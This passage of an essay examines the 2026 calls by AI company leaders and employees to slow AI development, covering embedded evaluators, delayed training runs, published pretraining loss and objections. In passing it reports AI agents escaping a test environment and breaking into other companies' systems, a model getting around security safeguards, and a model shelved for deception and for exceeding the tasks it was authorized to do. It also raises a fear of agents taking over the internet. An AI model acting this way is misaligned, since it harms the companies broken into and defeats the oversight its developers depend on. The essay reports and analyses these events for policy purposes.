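An experiment could get around this problem. Researchers could randomly assign investors and engineers to read either an unrelated article or one of three versions of the same forecast. The first version would describe only what AI might soon be able to do, the second would add the risk of extinction, and the third would add the risk that China develops such AI first. Researchers could then offer participants a real choice, such as whether to put part of their fee into an AI fund or apply for a capabilities job. If the first version attracted as many people as the second, the danger of extinction would not be what attracted them. AI companies already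 publish optimistic forecasts, so those people could be attracted without any campaign.

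## The 2026 calls from inside the companies for a slowdown

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a six-month pause. By mid-September 2026 all three had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help make that possible. Campaigners had wanted such statements for years, but the companies had reasons other than the campaigns to change their minds. In the same months, AI took over much of the work of building AI, and OpenAI had an alarming security incident.

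| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a security incident involving its own AI agents |
| July 28 | Employees of several AI companies publish a letter about the pace of AI |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agrees with him |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agree |
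| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 29 | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR staff have employee-like access |
| November 22 | OpenAI publishes its record of pretraining loss |
| November 30 | Amodei explains a delayed training run and announces a 14-day waiting period |
| December 4 | Anthropic publishes its own record of pretraining loss |

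### The June call and the July letter

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, was also impatient with governments, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

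On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The accident led to at least a brief pause, which the 2023 pause letter had failed to achieve.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out a week later. The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development.

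In a 2026 letter, 1,134 AI staff asked the US for a way to pace AI later, in case the technology advanced too fast for the people building it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Unlike the pause letter, it did not ask any company to stop or slow down, so there is no company compliance to measure.

The number of signatories rose from 1,134 at the launch to 1,171. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. Many managers signed the letter, whereas the Google employees who protested against Project Maven were opposing their managers. Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. John Schulman, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

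Several signatories explained that the speed of recent progress had alarmed them. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called it a shock. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds in 2023 for much the same reason.

### What OpenAI's role in the letter means

The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. He also said he had talked with White House officials about the need to control the pace of AI. According to Stan, both OpenAI and Anthropic had officially endorsed the letter.

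Altman's statement undermines any claim that the letter influenced OpenAI. OpenAI helped write the letter it endorsed, so it must have held at least part of that view before the letter became public. Its involvement may also help explain why the signatories made a request of the government but not of the companies. This is only a suspicion, because no public draft shows that OpenAI removed a tougher demand.

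The employees could still have influenced OpenAI earlier, while they were writing the letter. They could have shown managers a draft, and Altman could have supported it because he did not want to oppose hundreds of his own staff. Dated drafts and internal messages could show whether this happened. Without them, the incident that Altman said had shaken him a week earlier is a simpler explanation for his interest in a slower pace.

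The letter may have had more influence on companies that did not help write it. Employees of Google and Meta signed, but Stan names only OpenAI and Anthropic as official endorsers.

The signatories asked only the US government to act, and it gave them little. On September 29, President Trump and AI executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might help in an emergency, but it would not let anyone control the pace of development.

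### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and said publicly that the company was locked in a race. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, publicly agreed with him. Shaya Zarkesh also left around this time and later accused Anthropic of speeding up the race.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12, days after an employee had quit over safety (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was OpenAI's July incident. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable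 group of agents could take over the entire internet. He added that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that the plan would not require companies to halt training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

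Coxon's resignation may have led Amodei to publish sooner or write more urgently, but it probably did not produce the plan. Staff from METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an example of an outside evaluator, had been working at Anthropic since August 12. Amodei did not mention departing staff, but this proves little because he had reason not to admit that they had pressured him into acting. A draft from August would show whether he had decided by then to call for a slowdown.

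He also rejected the idea that the campaigners of 2023 had been right too early. He argued that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but people could have used the time for other work. The July signatories, who included Amodei, said that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. Governments and companies could have started developing those tools in 2023, however weak the models were.

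Isaac reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk quickly agreed in social media posts. Berkowitz (2026) put Altman's agreement in the headline, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Agreeing was a clear change for Altman, who told the Senate in May 2023 that he saw nothing that would make the next model too dangerous to train. But a social media post is the easiest kind of public statement to make, and as far as is publicly known, none of the three promised in his post to delay a particular model. Musk's company SpaceX was increasing its spending on AI at the time.

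### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began acting on its promise about evaluators within a week, when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators would observe models during training, talk to employees, check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Each company expected to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

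In October, Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators could examine this information and tell the public their conclusions.

METR's work at Anthropic began a month before the essay, so public pressure in September cannot have started it. The July incident and the employees' letter both came before August 12, but METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, and that relationship explains the choice of METR better than either of them. Pressure may have encouraged Anthropic to turn a limited review into a standing public commitment. No test result seems to have prompted that commitment.

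Campaigners have a better claim to indirect credit. METR had tested models for dangerous abilities for years and had proposed the first frontier safety frameworks. Without a group like METR, Anthropic would have had fewer people to invite.

Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that it shares a research center with some AI company staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

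METR has nevertheless published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the underlying assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

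Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and did. The public therefore has an outsider's conclusions and knows that evidence is missing. This is better than relying on the company alone, but an ordinary reader still doesn't have enough information to check the work.

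### The delayed training run and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's delayed training run comes closest to what the campaigners of 2023 asked for. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei denying that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He said Anthropic had acted "proactively" to hold itself to a higher standard. It had moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

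If his account is accurate, neither an incident at Anthropic nor a failed test explains the decision. The most likely explanation is that Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown in September and would have looked foolish if his own company had carried on as before. OpenAI's incident probably still mattered, because he had urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. Technical problems, which had held up GPT-5, are another possibility. Outsiders could not tell from a late start date whether a company was being careful or was not ready, though METR's staff might be able to.

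Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had since fallen below their initial price. A newly listed company has a reason to avoid telling investors that its next product will be late, so the announcement of the delay is somewhat more credible than another statement of concern.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The aim was to slow recursive self-improvement. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors.

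Amodei recommended that governments require a wait at least four times as long as the 14 days his company had agreed to on its own, though he called the shorter wait experimental and said it might grow. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave its capabilities researchers without the newest model about 12% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave them without it 50% to 75% of the time, though they could still use the previous model.

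### OpenAI's training delays and the shelved model

OpenAI held back its models for more concrete reasons. Altman attributed the July halt in training to the security incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards. In both cases the incident is enough to explain the decision. Years of warnings may have helped managers recognize the danger, but a company with no interest in AI safety would also want to stop its software from breaking into other companies.

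Test results best explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back.

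Still, OpenAI's managers did not release a model that had failed the company's tests. Campaigners had been asking for this since before the Seoul summit. They may deserve some credit for the tests and standards, even though they had nothing to do with the result. To estimate how much, it would help to know whether OpenAI would have released the same model under its 2023 rules.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due.

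### Why the companies published their pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to behave as an assistant. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 using natural logarithms. Perplexity expresses the same result in another form. Here it would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

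Companies usually keep these figures secret because they show competitors how well a model's training is going. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged this drawback in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) but said the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed it. He linked to Amodei's September essay and proposed that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

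Pachocki's link to the essay is some evidence that calls from inside the industry influenced OpenAI's decision to publish the data. No incident or test result would have required it to. But OpenAI may also have wanted to look cooperative while governments were considering new rules, or to show off how fast it was improving, and either motive would have led it to publish the same chart.

Twelve days after OpenAI published its data, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released his company's loss curve and said he was "responding in kind". OpenAI's example almost certainly prompted the release, or at least its timing. Public comparisons may have helped, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's when he thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

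Amodei has long argued that companies can push one another to behave better in this way. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He names no company or practice, so this is hard to check. The exchange over loss, in which OpenAI went first, is a smaller but much better documented example.

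### How fast the companies were moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on November 5, 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

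The main evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

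At twice its old rate, a company makes two years' worth of progress in one. At that rate, Anthropic would still have made about 21 months' worth of progress that year if it had stopped all its research for six weeks. It delayed only one stage of one model, so the effect on its overall pace was probably smaller.

The change was even sharper in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of those data for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

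The sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's models were becoming useful seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got all the delayed improvements at once. This fits the trouble the company had with GPT-5. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break, and METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

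Both sets of figures show how fast the companies were going when their leaders asked for a slowdown, but neither can show whether the calls worked. The change in OpenAI's loss began around February, four months before Anthropic's June call. METR's work at Anthropic ended on October 29, before the delayed training run was due to start. Any effect of the delays would appear in data from 2027.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic reported that its model had completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance work, to a professional standard. Its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each completed about 21%. Agreeing to a slower pace in September did not stop either company from selling a much better model two months later. The releases do not prove that the September statements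 were insincere, because the companies had probably begun training the models before then.

### Objections to the calls

Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'*, The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative opinion site, questioned who would benefit most from the legislation Amodei proposed. He wants frontier companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and limit AI self-improvement and the pace of development. A large company can absorb the cost of complying more easily than a small one. Anthropic has also begun paying for evaluators, so a law requiring them would mostly impose new costs on its rivals.

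Other parts of the proposal fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. According to Lotz, Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, whereas a company looking for easy rules would usually prefer one weak national law. His proposals have nevertheless met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. If Anthropic supported a final bill that restricted it more than its competitors, that would be strong evidence against capture.

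A second objection is that China would catch up. Axios reported that American companies and officials feared losing the lead if they slowed down alone, because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap. Amodei accepts much of this. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes coordinating among democracies, continuing to restrict chip exports to China, and seeking a limited agreement with it on safety.

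As Aschenbrenner had pointed out, a country can delay for safety only if no rival is close behind. A lead of a few months would be shorter than the year or two that Amodei would like to gain. Slowing the leaders could also slow their followers somewhat, because followers learn from the leaders' models, but nobody has shown how large that effect would be. Amodei also acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were keeping an agreement.

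The hardest objection to answer is that these proposals bind nobody. The White House accord and the Paris Call are voluntary, and Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait whenever it likes. The company had dropped its pledge to halt training only seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown. Embedded evaluators could not force a company to keep its promises, but they could tell the public if it broke one, which would make it harder to break promises quietly.

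Pachocki's common limits would have a similar weakness, because a company that reached a limit first would have to trust its rivals to stop there too. The companies would also need a comparable measure. OpenAI calculated its loss on its own private code, so its figure can't be compared directly with another company's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay below a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

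On November 30, Altman and Brockman also called for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But the companies may not be free to agree on such limits by themselves, since competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei warned in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
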